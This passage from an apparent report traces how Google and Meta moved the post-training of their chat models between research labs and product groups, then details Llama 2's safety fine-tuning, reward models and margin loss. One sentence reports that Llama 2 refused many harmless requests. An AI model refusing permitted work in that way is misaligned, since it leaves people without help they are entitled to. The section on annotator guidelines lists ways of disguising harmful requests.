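A month after Bard's release, on April 20, 2023, Pichai and Hassabis announced in *Google DeepMind* that Google's two main AI laboratories, DeepMind and Google Research's Brain team, would form one unit. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, would run it and lead the development of Google's most capable general AI systems. Jeff Dean, who had led Google's AI research, became chief scientist of both Google Research and the new lab. Dean's first major project would be the series of multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, that became Gemini.

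Hassabis (2023) named the next level of managers in *Announcing Google DeepMind*. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a veteran DeepMind researcher, would lead a new scientific board to oversee research, and Zoubin Ghahramani would report to Kavukcuoglu. Eli Collins, who co-signed Bard's launch announcement, would join Hassabis's leadership team as vice president of product, giving the lab a senior product executive from its first day.

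Hassabis gave speed as a reason for the merger, writing that the lab needed to work with "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" and to simplify its decisions. He also wanted it to work with Google's product divisions to deliver research and products that would improve billions of lives. Pichai expected the combination to "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". Both men promised to develop AI safely and responsibly, and Pichai said the new unit would build more capable systems more safely, but neither explained in his note how the merger would make this possible.

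*Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt not to fall behind. Two people familiar with the matter said that Dean was leaving management and would no longer oversee large teams. People inside the company had typically seen DeepMind as a place for ideas with no direct use in Google's products. But in February, Alphabet had already announced that it would stop counting DeepMind among its "Other Bets", its investments with less immediate impact, and include it in corporate costs because other businesses were using DeepMind's technology.

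Neither announcement mentioned Bard, and Hsiao's team stayed in Knowledge & Information. Responsible AI remained one of the subjects of a smaller Google Research under Manyika. The merger put most of the people who built Google's language models in one lab, but the people who ran its chatbot, many of the people who studied the chatbot's possible harms, and the release reviewers each worked in a separate organization.

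That arrangement could work well if the four teams talked to each other constantly. If a responsible AI researcher found that Bard gave worse answers to questions in African American English, the fix might be new comparisons from raters, a change to the reward model or better pretraining data. A different manager, with different deadlines, could be in charge of each. No public account shows how often such requests stalled, but when Google's leaders later moved nearly all of the teams, one reason they gave was to shorten the distance between them.

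### Who the Gemini reports credit

Google announced the first Gemini models in December 2023 and began using one of them in Bard. Unlike the LaMDA paper, the technical report, *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023), lists the project's leaders and their areas of work. That list is the best public evidence of who ran the post-training.

The list names David Silver and Slav Petrov as co-leads of fine-tuning. Silver had led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, which beat a world champion at the board game Go, and Petrov was a language researcher at Google Research. Melvin Johnson, who had worked on Google's translation systems, led instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Ioannis Antonoglou and Julian Schrittwieser, two DeepMind researchers known for game-playing systems, co-led reinforcement learning techniques. People from both of the merged laboratories thus shared responsibility for post-training.

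Amelia Glaese is named as the lead for human data. She had been one of two technical leads on Sparrow, DeepMind's chatbot with separate scores for raters' preferences and for broken rules. So an alignment researcher was responsible for the data used in preference training, rather than only commenting from outside. Gemini may not have used Sparrow's two kinds of judgement, though, and she may have had little say over the final reward.

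Jilin Chen, who had published on fairness in machine learning at Google, led safety. Safety was one of more than a dozen areas, which also included text, data, tool use, evaluation and computing infrastructure. Collins led product. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu were the program leads, and Dean and Oriol Vinyals, a DeepMind researcher, led the overall technical work.

A later version of the report covers the chatbot in more detail and adds separate leaders for the Gemini app. Jack Krawczyk, who had managed the Bard product under Hsiao, led product for the app. Ed Chi, Heng-Tze Cheng and Cosmo Du led its research. Chi and Cheng had both co-written the LaMDA paper.

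The same version distinguishes two kinds of finished model. Google tuned one for conversation in the Gemini app and the other for developers who build software on Gemini. Both went through supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and RLHF. Because the two kinds served different purposes, one team could not simply hand a finished model to the other. A developer may want terse output in a strict format, while someone chatting on a phone expects an explanation and perhaps a follow-up question. Raters who judge answers for one purpose will not always pick the answer that suits the other.

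The credits, which list the app's leaders separately, suggest that both the lab and the chatbot's own researchers worked on post-training before Google put them in one organization. They don't show how the work was divided. The report gives areas of work only for the leads, and lists hundreds of other contributors by name alone, in random order within each role. A core contributor might have designed the reward model or kept the computers running. Job titles also don't show who made the decision when leads disagreed. A safety lead may have been able to stop a training run, or may have had to persuade the fine-tuning leads each time.

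Later lists are even less informative. The 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 names more than 3,000 people, and the first letters of the first names at the top spell out a sentence about Gemini models being able to think. The order of the names therefore doesn't show who was responsible for post-training.

### The moves of 2024

In April 2024, Pichai told staff in *Building for our AI future* that the remaining teams that built AI models in Google Research would join Google DeepMind. The change would put the work that needed the most computing power in one place and give product divisions a single point of contact when they wanted to build on a model. Google Research kept its work on computing systems, basic machine learning and algorithms, and applied science.

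Google Research's Responsible AI teams moved with the model builders, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", in Pichai's words. Google had recently moved other responsibility teams to Trust and Safety, where it was investing more in testing. Pichai said the changes would make responsibility and accountability clearer, and that Google was standardizing its launch requirements for AI features.

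The timing suggests another explanation. Fox Business' *Google consolidates AI-focused DeepMind, Research teams* points out that the note followed a controversy over historically inaccurate pictures of people, which had led Google to suspend part of Gemini's image generation. Pichai did not mention the incident in his note, but he wrote that Google had to be the best at deploying "accurate, trustworthy, and transparent" AI products. The reorganization moved responsibility staff nearer to the models and reduced the number of managers involved. An embarrassing failure would have given Pichai a good reason to want the first change, and could have given him a reason to want the second.

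Six months later, on October 17, Pichai (2024) announced in *The AI opportunity* that Hsiao's Gemini app team would also join Google DeepMind under Hassabis. He said the aim was to improve feedback between the teams, deploy new models in the app faster, continue the product's momentum, and "make our post-training work proceed more efficiently". Assistant teams that worked on devices and the home went instead to the division that makes Google's phones and Android software. Raghavan left his post to become Google's chief technologist.

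The brief remark about post-training is the clearest official evidence that the lab and the app team had divided the work. If either had done all of it alone, moving the app team into the lab would do little for post-training. The division probably caused repeated work. For example, if users complained that answers had become too long, the app team might collect new ratings that favored shorter answers and retune the model, then have to retune again when the lab delivered a new base model. Under one management, the lab can include those ratings in its own post-training from the start.

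Google's three main groups of chat staff moved as follows:

| Period | Builders of language models | Chatbot team | Responsible AI researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | Google Research and, separately, DeepMind | No public chatbot yet; LaMDA's developers in Google Research | Google Research, with others at DeepMind |
| After April 2023 | Mostly Google DeepMind | Knowledge & Information | Google Research, with others at Google DeepMind |
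| After April 2024 | Google DeepMind | Knowledge & Information | Google DeepMind, with others in Trust and Safety |
| After October 2024 | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind, with others in Trust and Safety |

In 2025, the people who post-trained Google's chatbot worked in Google DeepMind. The usual summary, that chat training moved into product groups, is reasonably accurate for the first half of 2023. LaMDA had been a research project, and Bard was a product run by the Assistant organization. But researchers still produced the models behind it, and by the end of 2024 Google DeepMind had taken in the product team as well.

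Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, describes a less official account of why the lab gained so much, in which Hassabis demanded more control after the 2024 image failure and got it. The app team's move to the lab that October would fit this account. In his note, Pichai gave efficiency as the only reason for the move. Both explanations can be true, since an executive who has to answer for a chatbot's mistakes will naturally want authority over the people who tune it.

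The contract raters stayed outside the company even after the lab took over the chatbot team. In December 2024, TechCrunch reported that the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic had changed its instructions for rating Gemini's answers. Raters could previously skip prompts that needed expertise they lacked, such as in coding or mathematics. Under the new instructions, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about what they didn't know. Google said that raters did a wide range of tasks, and that their ratings did not directly affect its algorithms but were useful in aggregate.

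### Google DeepMind in late 2026

Hsiao stepped down as head of the Gemini app in April 2025, and Josh Woodward, who ran Google Labs, the company's group for experimental products, replaced her. Two months later Pichai made Kavukcuoglu, by then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, Google's first chief AI architect. According to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025), he would report directly to Pichai. He kept his DeepMind post, so he was now supposed to both improve Gemini and get it into Google's products.

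Kavukcuoglu took over all of Google DeepMind on August 5, 2026, as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Pichai and Hassabis announced the change in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the teams for the Gemini app and for developers. Hassabis became chair of the lab and Alphabet's chief scientist. He advises on models and research but no longer runs daily operations.

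The reshuffle changed less in practice than the job titles suggest. For *Exclusive-Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, Cai (2026) interviewed seven people who knew about Gemini's development. Five said Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year. Two said Hassabis had handed management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting the model in 2023. If those two are right, the app team that moved "under Demis" in October 2024 joined a lab where he was already leaving Gemini largely to others.

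Much of Gemini's original leadership has left Google. Dean left in August to found Discovery Loop, which aims to automate research, and Vinyals and Quoc Le joined him (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the LaMDA paper and later returned to Google to help lead Gemini, left for OpenAI in June. According to Constantin, Kavukcuoglu is the only Gemini co-lead still at Google.

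Google's undated *Featured authors* list, which already shows Hassabis as chair, gives Woodward's title as vice president for Google Labs, the Gemini app and AI Studio, a tool for developers. For the app, Woodward is part of Kavukcuoglu's organization, but Manyika's title includes Labs as well as Research, so Woodward's job seems to span two parts of the company. In the August announcement, neither Pichai nor Hassabis named a head of post-training or described how the model teams and the app team divide the work.

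The lab also expected to lose some of its safety staff that summer. Its AI responsibility team, of about 90 people, was due to transfer to global affairs. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), a Russian news item that draws on the American outlet Quartz, dated the transfer to early September. The team tests Google's models for risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies how chatbots affect their users psychologically. Helen King, the vice president who leads the team, said that its work would not change and that it would keep its access to the lab, its computing resources and its headcount. Google said that combining its safety and responsibility teams would give them more influence over models and products.

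If the transfer went ahead as planned, it partly reversed the move of April 2024, when Google argued that responsibility staff should be close to the people who build models. Testing a model for dangerous knowledge is a different job from writing the examples or building the reward model that make it refuse to share that knowledge, and the descriptions of the transferring team cover only the testing and research on users. The transfer therefore does not show that Google DeepMind's post-training lost its safety researchers. The two jobs still depend on each other. If a tester finds that Gemini will explain how to culture a pathogen, the result has to reach engineers who can train the behavior away and have time to do it.

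### Research lab or product organization?

One could object that the training team's place on the org chart hardly matters, because Google did move chat training into a product organization by turning its research lab into one. If a product group is a part of the company judged by the products it ships, Google DeepMind has come to look much like one.

The lab runs an app that, according to Pichai, had more than 950 million monthly users in August 2026. The lab's leader is also chief AI architect, a post Pichai created to get Gemini into the rest of Google's products. Hassabis called the lab "the AI engine room of Google". Cai describes the August changes as a further erosion of the lab's autonomy, and reports that leaders told staff several nontechnical teams were moving to the corporate side. Sergey Brin, who holds no executive title, had spent months urging key staff to concentrate on Gemini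 and catch up with competitors.

Three of the lab's engineers agree. They told Nolan (2026), for *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, that the lab was being partly absorbed into the company and losing some of its independence. One said that in 2025 Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while competitors pulled ahead in coding. Anonymous engineers at a lab that had just missed several deadlines may be inclined to blame management. But if the account is right, commercial aims influenced which abilities the lab worked on, and post-training is one of the main stages where engineers act on such priorities.

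Google partly rejects this reading. A spokesperson told Nolan that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu, and disputed that power was moving from London to California. But the Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) describes AI leadership becoming concentrated at Google's headquarters in Mountain View. Kavukcuoglu is also a longtime researcher who started DeepMind's deep learning team and led its work on DQN, a system that learned to play Atari games, and on WaveNet, which generates speech. The lab still does scientific and frontier research that no chatbot needs, and few ordinary product groups do anything comparable.

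The objection is mostly right about the lab's priorities, and moving chat training into a research organization did not necessarily make it more cautious. Hassabis had presented the lab as a source of products since the day of the merger, so the change was one of degree. But Google's arrangement still differs from one in which an Assistant unit tunes someone else's model. A safety researcher in Google DeepMind who wants to change the reward model, or to add dangerous prompts to the training data, works in the same organization as the people who can do it, under the same senior executive. That executive also has to improve an app and catch up with competitors, and he decides what comes first when those aims conflict.

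## How did Llama move from Meta's research lab to a product group?

Meta moved its language models out of research faster and more completely than Google did. FAIR, Meta's Fundamental AI Research lab, released the first LLaMA on February 24, 2023. Three days later, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced a product group for generative AI. That group, GenAI, released Llama 2 and a chat version in July, and presented both the pretraining and the preference training as its own work. At Google during those months, separate organizations built the language model and ran the chatbot.

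### What FAIR released

The first LLaMA was a set of four pretrained models with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, not a chatbot. In *LLaMA*, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) described training the models only on publicly available text. They trained small models on far more text than usual because a small model costs less to run once trained. The 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's GPT-3, which is more than ten times larger, on most of their tests.

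The researchers offered the models to other researchers and used existing tests to measure bias and toxic language. Their only post-training was a brief experiment with fine-tuning on instructions.

FAIR had published a chatbot, BlenderBot 3, and then a language model, both without preference training. GenAI took over the pretrained language model and some of the people who had made it, and added preference training. It is therefore slightly misleading to say that Meta's preference training moved from FAIR to GenAI.

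The fourteen LLaMA authors gave their affiliation as "Meta AI", the name of the division that Andrew Bosworth had broken up the previous June, so affiliation lines are evidently only a rough guide to how the company was organized. The evidence for who made Llama 2 is better, because both reporters and its own authors credit GenAI.

### Zuckerberg's "top-level product group"

Zuckerberg announced the group in posts on Facebook and Instagram on February 27. According to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products*, he wanted a "top-level product group" to "turbocharge" the company's work on generative AI. The group would start with creative tools and later develop "AI personas" to help people. He mentioned chat in WhatsApp and Messenger, filters and ad formats for Instagram, and video.

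Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had spent 16 years at Apple before joining Meta in 2020, would lead the group and report to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. Other researchers would stay outside the group to do longer-term work, including academic research that Meta would continue to publish. Barinka (2023), in *Meta's Mark Zuckerberg goes big in the chatbot wars*, reported that the group would start with dozens of employees from teams across the company. She took the fact that Al-Dahle would report to Cox as a sign that Meta meant to build the technology into all its products.

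Zuckerberg's post was about features, and neither news report mentions a plan to hand Llama to the new group. The handover became visible over the following months as the group grew. By the time Meta was preparing Llama 2, GenAI had attracted over 2,000 applications from inside the company and already had hundreds of members, drawn from various teams, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in The Decoder's *Meta reportedly shifting resources from AI research to generative AI for products*. Meta was also moving hardware from research to the product group.

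### Who carried over

Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Llama 2*, list 68 authors under the heading "GenAI, Meta". Six of them had also signed the LLaMA paper. The appendix sorts the authors by role and thanks some people who were not authors, so it is possible to see what became of all fourteen:

| LLaMA authors | Place in the Llama 2 paper |
|---|---|
| Hugo Touvron, Naman Goyal | Science and engineering leadership |
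| Aurelien Rodriguez | Technical and management leadership |
| Marie-Anne Lachaux, Thibaut Lavril, Xavier Martinet | Core contributors |
| Armand Joulin, Edouard Grave, Guillaume Lample, Timothee Lacroix | Thanked as members of the original team who "helped get this work started" |
| Gautier Izacard, Baptiste Rozière, Eric Hambro, Faisal Azhar | Neither authors nor thanked |

All six people who carried over from the first paper had senior or central roles, and Touvron is the first author of both papers. But 62 of the 68 authors were new to Llama, including ten of the thirteen people in the two leadership groups.

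Many of the newcomers had worked on Meta's other language models. The paper on Galactica, a model for scientific writing, shares eight of its nine authors with the Llama 2 paper, more than the LLaMA paper does. Thomas Scialom, one of the eight, shares the role of corresponding author on Llama 2 with Touvron. Meta had withdrawn Galactica's public demo within days in November 2022 after critics showed that it wrote convincing nonsense, so a good part of GenAI's team had already seen a model fail in public.

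Most of FAIR's specialists in chatbot safety did not move to GenAI, or at least are not listed as authors on the Llama 2 paper. Of those who had worked on BlenderBot 3, Eric Smith is a core contributor to Llama 2, but Jing Xu, Da Ju, Y-Lan Boureau, Jason Weston and Megan Ung are not among the authors. Weston and Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, reviewed an early version of the paper. GenAI did have people who worked on safety, since the paper also credits a large internal red team. But the small group that had both trained FAIR's chatbot and built its safeguards did not simply continue its work on the new one.

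The product group also finished work that researchers had started. According to the paper's model card, training took place between January and July 2023, so it began weeks before GenAI existed. Meta pretrained the models partly on the Research Super Cluster, a set of machines for research, and partly on its production clusters. These documents don't give a date on which Llama stopped being a research project.

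### Two model teams and too few processors

FAIR had built more than one large language model. McKay, in *Meta AI's Internal Struggle Over Resources and Talent Retention*, summarizes a 2023 report by The Information on a dispute between two teams inside the lab. One team, mostly in the United States, had released OPT-175B, the model underlying BlenderBot 3, in 2022. The other, in Paris, was working on the smaller Llama and believed it was getting too little computing power compared with the OPT team. The dispute went up the chain of command but was not resolved.

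Touvron, Lavril and colleagues estimated that training the largest LLaMA model took about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 processors, or roughly a million processor-hours. Pretraining the Llama 2 family took 3.3 million hours on the same type of processor. A lab can't run many projects of that size at once, so a team that loses the quarrel over processors may have to wait months.

Antoine Bordes, who ran FAIR's Paris lab, resigned a week before LLaMA's release. According to McKay, he was overworked and burned out from working California hours. His exit deepened the divide, and people left both teams. Meta eventually dropped OPT and moved members of both teams to Llama 2. The author lists fit this account. Four of OPT's nineteen authors (Goyal, Moya Chen, Todor Mihaylov and Punit Singh Koura) co-wrote the Llama 2 paper, and Goyal also co-wrote the first LLaMA paper.

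Pineau, who headed the research lab, told The Information that a group of leaders from different parts of the business decided roughly every month who got computing power, and she admitted to "some tension" between the Llama team and others. This probably affected safety research too, because a FAIR researcher who wanted to train a large model to study its faults would have been competing with teams that had a product to deliver.

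### How many of LLaMA's authors left

Before Llama 2 came out, The Wall Street Journal reported that eight of the nineteen OPT authors had left Meta and that six of the fourteen LLaMA authors had left or announced that they were leaving. In the later report that McKay summarizes, more than half of the LLaMA authors, so at least eight, had left. Some joined AI startups or other large technology companies, and Lample and Lacroix co-founded the French AI startup Mistral.

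The eight LLaMA authors missing from the Llama 2 author list are not the same group as the eight or more who left, so these counts don't correspond directly to the table above. Rozière, for instance, was the first author of Code Llama, a programming model that Meta published in August 2023. Rodriguez helped lead Llama 2 and left afterward. A court order of November 2024 treats him as a former employee, along with Lample, Grave and Susan Zhang, the first author of the OPT paper.

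Some researchers may have left because Meta put a product group in charge. McKay reports that part of the unhappiness was about FAIR drifting from open-ended research toward products, and that GenAI took several people from an already shrinking pool of researchers. But the dispute over processors began before GenAI existed, and Bordes resigned before Zuckerberg announced the group. Meta had also begun companywide layoffs in November 2022, and competitors were bidding for anyone who had trained a large model. The departures left few members of the original team to explain its choices to the people who took over.

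### What the court records add

The most likely source of a sworn account of the move was Kadrey v. Meta, a copyright case in which a group of writers sued over the books in Llama's training data. The public documents show something about who made decisions, but almost nothing about how FAIR and GenAI divided the work.

In September 2024, Meta tried to stop the writers' lawyers from deposing Zuckerberg. Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block the deposition (*Discovery Order*, 2024). He wrote that the plaintiffs had submitted evidence that Zuckerberg was the chief decision maker for the generative AI branch, for the development of its language models, and on whether to release the language model openly. Allowing a deposition takes much less proof than a trial, but the ruling suggests that authority over Llama's release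 lay well above both the researchers and any safety staff.

Meta also tried to prevent or limit questioning of Cox. In a second *Discovery Order* from the same court (2024), Hixson complained that the company had provided "zero information" about what Cox, its chief product officer, did or whom he oversaw, so the order doesn't help establish how closely he supervised GenAI.

The people who could describe the division of work testified. According to a joint letter in *Kadrey, et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), the plaintiffs' lawyers questioned Pineau and two of Llama 2's technical managers, Sergey Edunov and Melanie Kambadur. They questioned Kambadur first, then Pineau and Edunov on the same day in November 2024. The letter is about whether Meta had handed over documents too late, and the parties filed some of the exhibits under seal.

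### The break-up of the Responsible AI team

While GenAI grew, Meta still had a separate Responsible AI team, which Bosworth's 2022 reorganization had placed in a unit called Social Impact. Meta had formed the team in 2019 to look for problems in its approach to AI, such as models learning from data that wasn't diverse enough, according to Startup Daily's *Not responsible*. Maginative's *Meta Disbands Responsible AI Team* describes the team's work across many of the company's divisions, including on algorithmic bias, the subject of Meta's settlement with the US Department of Justice over discriminatory housing ads.

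Most of this work had nothing to do with chatbots. An ad system can show apartment listings to some groups of people and hide them from others without generating any text. A researcher who can measure that kind of unfairness has skills that would help test a chat model, but building a reward model is a different job.

Meta's Responsible AI team had already been shrinking when Meta split it up in November 2023. Several of its leaders had left, and Meta had laid off some members earlier that year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. A spokesperson confirmed that most of the remaining members would move to GenAI and others to the AI Infrastructure team, according to Newsio's *Facebook-parent Meta breaks up its Responsible AI team* (2023).

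Meta presented the change as a way to put more resources into generative AI, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023). Spokesperson Jon Carvill said Meta would "continue to prioritise and invest in safe and responsible AI development", and that the team's former members would keep supporting this work across the company. IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* quotes both promises.

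Critics concluded from the break-up that Meta cared less about safety than before. TechTarget wrote that the company had moved in the opposite direction just as the push for government regulation was gaining momentum, and Maginative wrote that the change raised serious questions about ethical AI at Meta. The earlier layoffs and the closure of the Responsible Innovation team in 2022 form a pattern that supports the critics' view. But the break-up alone doesn't show that safety work on Meta's chat models decreased, because most of the team was moving into the organization that chose those models' training data and set their rewards.

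Whether the move helped depends on what the transferred staff did next, and Meta reportedly gave no figure more precise than "most" for how many moved. Chat training gained considerable expertise if most of them worked on the safety of Llama's answers, but if they took ordinary engineering jobs, Meta lost a safety team and its chatbots gained little. The break-up did some harm in either case, because staff who answer to the head of a generative AI product group have less reason to spend a month on housing ads. Carvill promised continued support across the company, but the staff could provide it for such work only if their new managers allowed time.

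Meta released Llama 2 four months before breaking up its Responsible AI team, so the transfer of staff from that team to GenAI could not have affected the model's safety training. Llama 3, which Meta was training by January 2024, was the first model the staff who moved could have worked on from inside GenAI.

### From GenAI to Meta Superintelligence Labs

On January 18, 2024, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would bring FAIR and GenAI together. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, called it a merger of the company's two advanced AI divisions and compared it to Google's merger of Brain and DeepMind. Zuckerberg now wanted "full general intelligence", meaning AI that can reason, plan, write code and remember, because he thought the best assistants would need all of these abilities. Kahn saw the announcement as partly an effort to recruit researchers. Zuckerberg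 had told The Verge that many of the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems, and he emphasized how many processors Meta was buying.

The merger was loose, and FAIR was still a separate unit when Meta reorganized again sixteen months later. In May 2025, Cox divided Meta's generative AI organization in two, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google*. Connor Hayes would lead an AI products team responsible for the Meta AI assistant and the AI features in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel would lead AGI Foundations, which included the Llama models and work on reasoning, multimedia and voice. FAIR stayed outside both, though one of its multimedia teams moved to AGI Foundations.

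Cox wrote that he wanted to give each organization more ownership while "minimizing (but making explicit) team dependencies". Dependencies are hard to minimize for a chat assistant, because improving its answers often means retraining the underlying model. Google had ended a similar separation seven months earlier by moving the Gemini app team into Google DeepMind. Axios does not report which of Meta's two new teams would tune the assistant's answers.

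The arrangement barely lasted the summer. Zuckerberg created Meta Superintelligence Labs and put Alexandr Wang in charge as chief AI officer. Wang had co-founded Scale AI, whose products include the human labels and comparisons that engineers use for preference training. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) retells the two men's account of how a phone call led to the new organization. Meta's chief financial officer had warned that failure would be "very, very bad in financial terms", and Witman puts the bet at more than $100 billion.

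In August 2025 Wang divided the new organization into four parts: TBD Lab, a small group that would train the largest models; FAIR; a products and applied research team; and an infrastructure team. The reorganization dissolved AGI Foundations. One executive now oversaw research, model training and product work, a structure close to Google's, though Google had reached it differently. Meta's research lab and its Llama models were back in the same organization, two and a half years after Meta had moved Llama out of the lab.

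### Who trains Meta's chat models in late 2026

Meta's chat models now come from Meta Superintelligence Labs. The current family, Muse, launched with an assistant of the same name. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in September that Tulloch had delayed his departure until after the successful open release of the models. Two weeks earlier, Luke Metz had joined Meta from OpenAI, where he had returned only that year after a period at the startup Thinking Machines Lab (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). Senior people are coming and going so quickly that any list of who runs post-training at Meta could be out of date within months.

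Meta was reorganizing the rest of the company too. In June, *Meta Reassigns 7,000 To AI Teams* (Chandler, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg had laid off 8,000 employees and moved another 7,000 to new AI teams.

That same month, Meta hired the founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a safety startup that had worked with Anthropic, OpenAI and the US government's standards institute. It looked like Meta's largest investment in safety researchers for years. One founder, Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor known for her work on AI safety, became Meta's vice president of AI research. Song says her goal is "economically valuable" agents that add to what people can do without replacing them (Hale, 2026, *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents*). Meta said it made the hires because its systems had to stay stable and reliable as it served billions of users and developed more advanced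 agents.

Meta's arrangement with Virtue AI ended after about three months. Gold (2026) broke the news on October 2 in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*, quoting a Meta spokesperson as saying that "the arrangement didn't work out as planned". The spokesperson, Andy Stone, blamed a clash of working styles, according to the Korean news report *메타, AI 안전 전문가들 영입 3개월 만에 해고* (전, 2026). Stone added that Meta Superintelligence Labs was still focused on safety, alignment and risk management. The Korean report names Song and her co-founders Bo Li and Sanmi Koyejo among the hires, but it doesn't list everyone who lost a job.

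A clash of working styles could mean many things. The newcomers may have wanted more time for testing than the product schedule allowed, which would be worrying, or they may have been academics who disliked working in a very large company. Public information doesn't show which explanation, if either, is right. Stone did say that Meta's safety and alignment work belongs to the same organization that trains the models, but not how many people do that work or who leads it.

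*Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Wang was still chief AI officer in late November, when he called on the industry to fundamentally rethink how it develops advanced systems. He is well placed to act on that advice because he runs the organization that trains Meta's models and employs its remaining safety researchers.

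## How did Meta's product group train Llama 2 for safety?

GenAI, Meta's product group, first trained Llama 2's chat version to imitate good answers. It then used human comparisons of answers to build two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and trained the chat model to score well on both. Touvron and colleagues described the method in far more detail than Google has given for Bard, including formulas, experiments and examples of the model's mistakes. Much of the method came from safety research at other companies. The finished model rarely gave harmful answers in tests, but it also refused many harmless requests, which Meta tried to correct in Llama 3.

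### The written examples

GenAI's engineers began supervised fine-tuning with millions of examples from public collections of instructions and answers, but many were too similar or of too low quality to teach a model conversation. A much smaller set that Meta commissioned from annotation companies gave better results, and the engineers stopped collecting at 27,540 examples. They then compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the fine-tuned model and found that the model's were often just as good. As a result, they had annotators spend more of their time comparing model answers.

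Some of the examples were about safety. For these, an annotator wrote a prompt that might provoke a bad answer, then wrote the answer the model should give. Meta's instructions covered three categories of risk: illegal activities, hateful or harmful activities such as self-harm, and unqualified advice on medicine, money or law. They also listed ways to disguise a request, such as role play, misspellings and false premises. A good answer dealt with any immediate danger, explained the risks, and added further information if possible. In one example, a user asked for a brutal roast with swearing, and the annotator wrote a refusal that suggested constructive feedback. The user had agreed to the insults by asking for them, so this example taught the model to avoid rudeness rather than danger.

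Meta told annotators to put harmlessness first when safety and helpfulness conflicted. To be selected, candidates took four tests. In one, they had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers, including some on sensitive topics. In another, they had to match the team's own judgments on more than 26 of 31 questions. Llama 2 was therefore trained on the preferences of people whom Meta had chosen partly for sharing its views. This made their labels more consistent, and it gave whoever wrote the criteria more influence than any single annotator.

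After a few thousand safety examples, GenAI switched entirely to preference training for safety. By then the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's.

### 1.4 million comparisons

Meta's annotators made 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches, the first with about 5,600 and the last with nearly 250,000. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read answers from two versions of the model and chose the better one, then rated it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. GenAI collected fresh comparisons for each new version of the chat model, because a reward model becomes less accurate when it scores kinds of answers that were not in its training data.

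Annotators compared answers for safety and for helpfulness in separate tasks, because an answer can be helpful but unsafe, such as detailed instructions for making a bomb. In the safety task, they wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, picked the safest answer, and labeled each answer as safe or unsafe. GenAI excluded any comparison in which an annotator had preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. In 18% of the remaining comparisons, only the preferred answer was safe, and in 47% both were. In the other 35% neither was safe, so those comparisons trained the reward model to favor the less harmful of two unsafe answers.

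A single reward model can struggle to learn both helpfulness and safety, because whether a polite refusal is a good response depends on the prompt. GenAI therefore trained a separate reward model for each goal. Guessing would match the annotators' choices 50% of the time. On Meta's safety comparisons, the safety model matched them 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. On the helpfulness comparisons, the safety model scored 56.2% and the helpfulness model 63.2%.

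The average gain of 1.7 points on safety understates the case for a second reward model. The averages are low mainly because annotators saw little difference between many of the answers. Where they had rated one answer significantly better, the safety model was right 94.3% of the time and the helpfulness model 89.9%, so the safety model made a little over half as many mistakes. The helpfulness model had also trained on some of the safety data, which probably narrowed the gap. But these figures compare two specialized models and don't show how well one combined model would have done.

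### The ranking loss

Engineers train a reward model by reducing its loss, a number that is high when the model's scores disagree with the annotators' choices. GenAI started from a standard formula:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, σ turns that into 0.69, and the loss is about 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, the loss would be about 1.17.

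This formula ignores how strongly the annotator preferred the answer. GenAI therefore subtracted a margin, which was larger for stronger preferences:

loss = −log σ(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer − margin)

With a margin of 1, the difference in the example falls from 0.8 to −0.2 and the loss rises to about 0.80. The reward model has still ranked the answers correctly, but training now pushes it harder to widen the gap. GenAI tried two sets of margins, which give these losses for the same two scores:

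| Annotator's rating | Small margin | Loss | Large margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 1 | 0.80 | 3 | 2.31 |
| Better | 2/3 | 0.63 | 2 | 1.46 |
| Slightly better | 1/3 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.37 |

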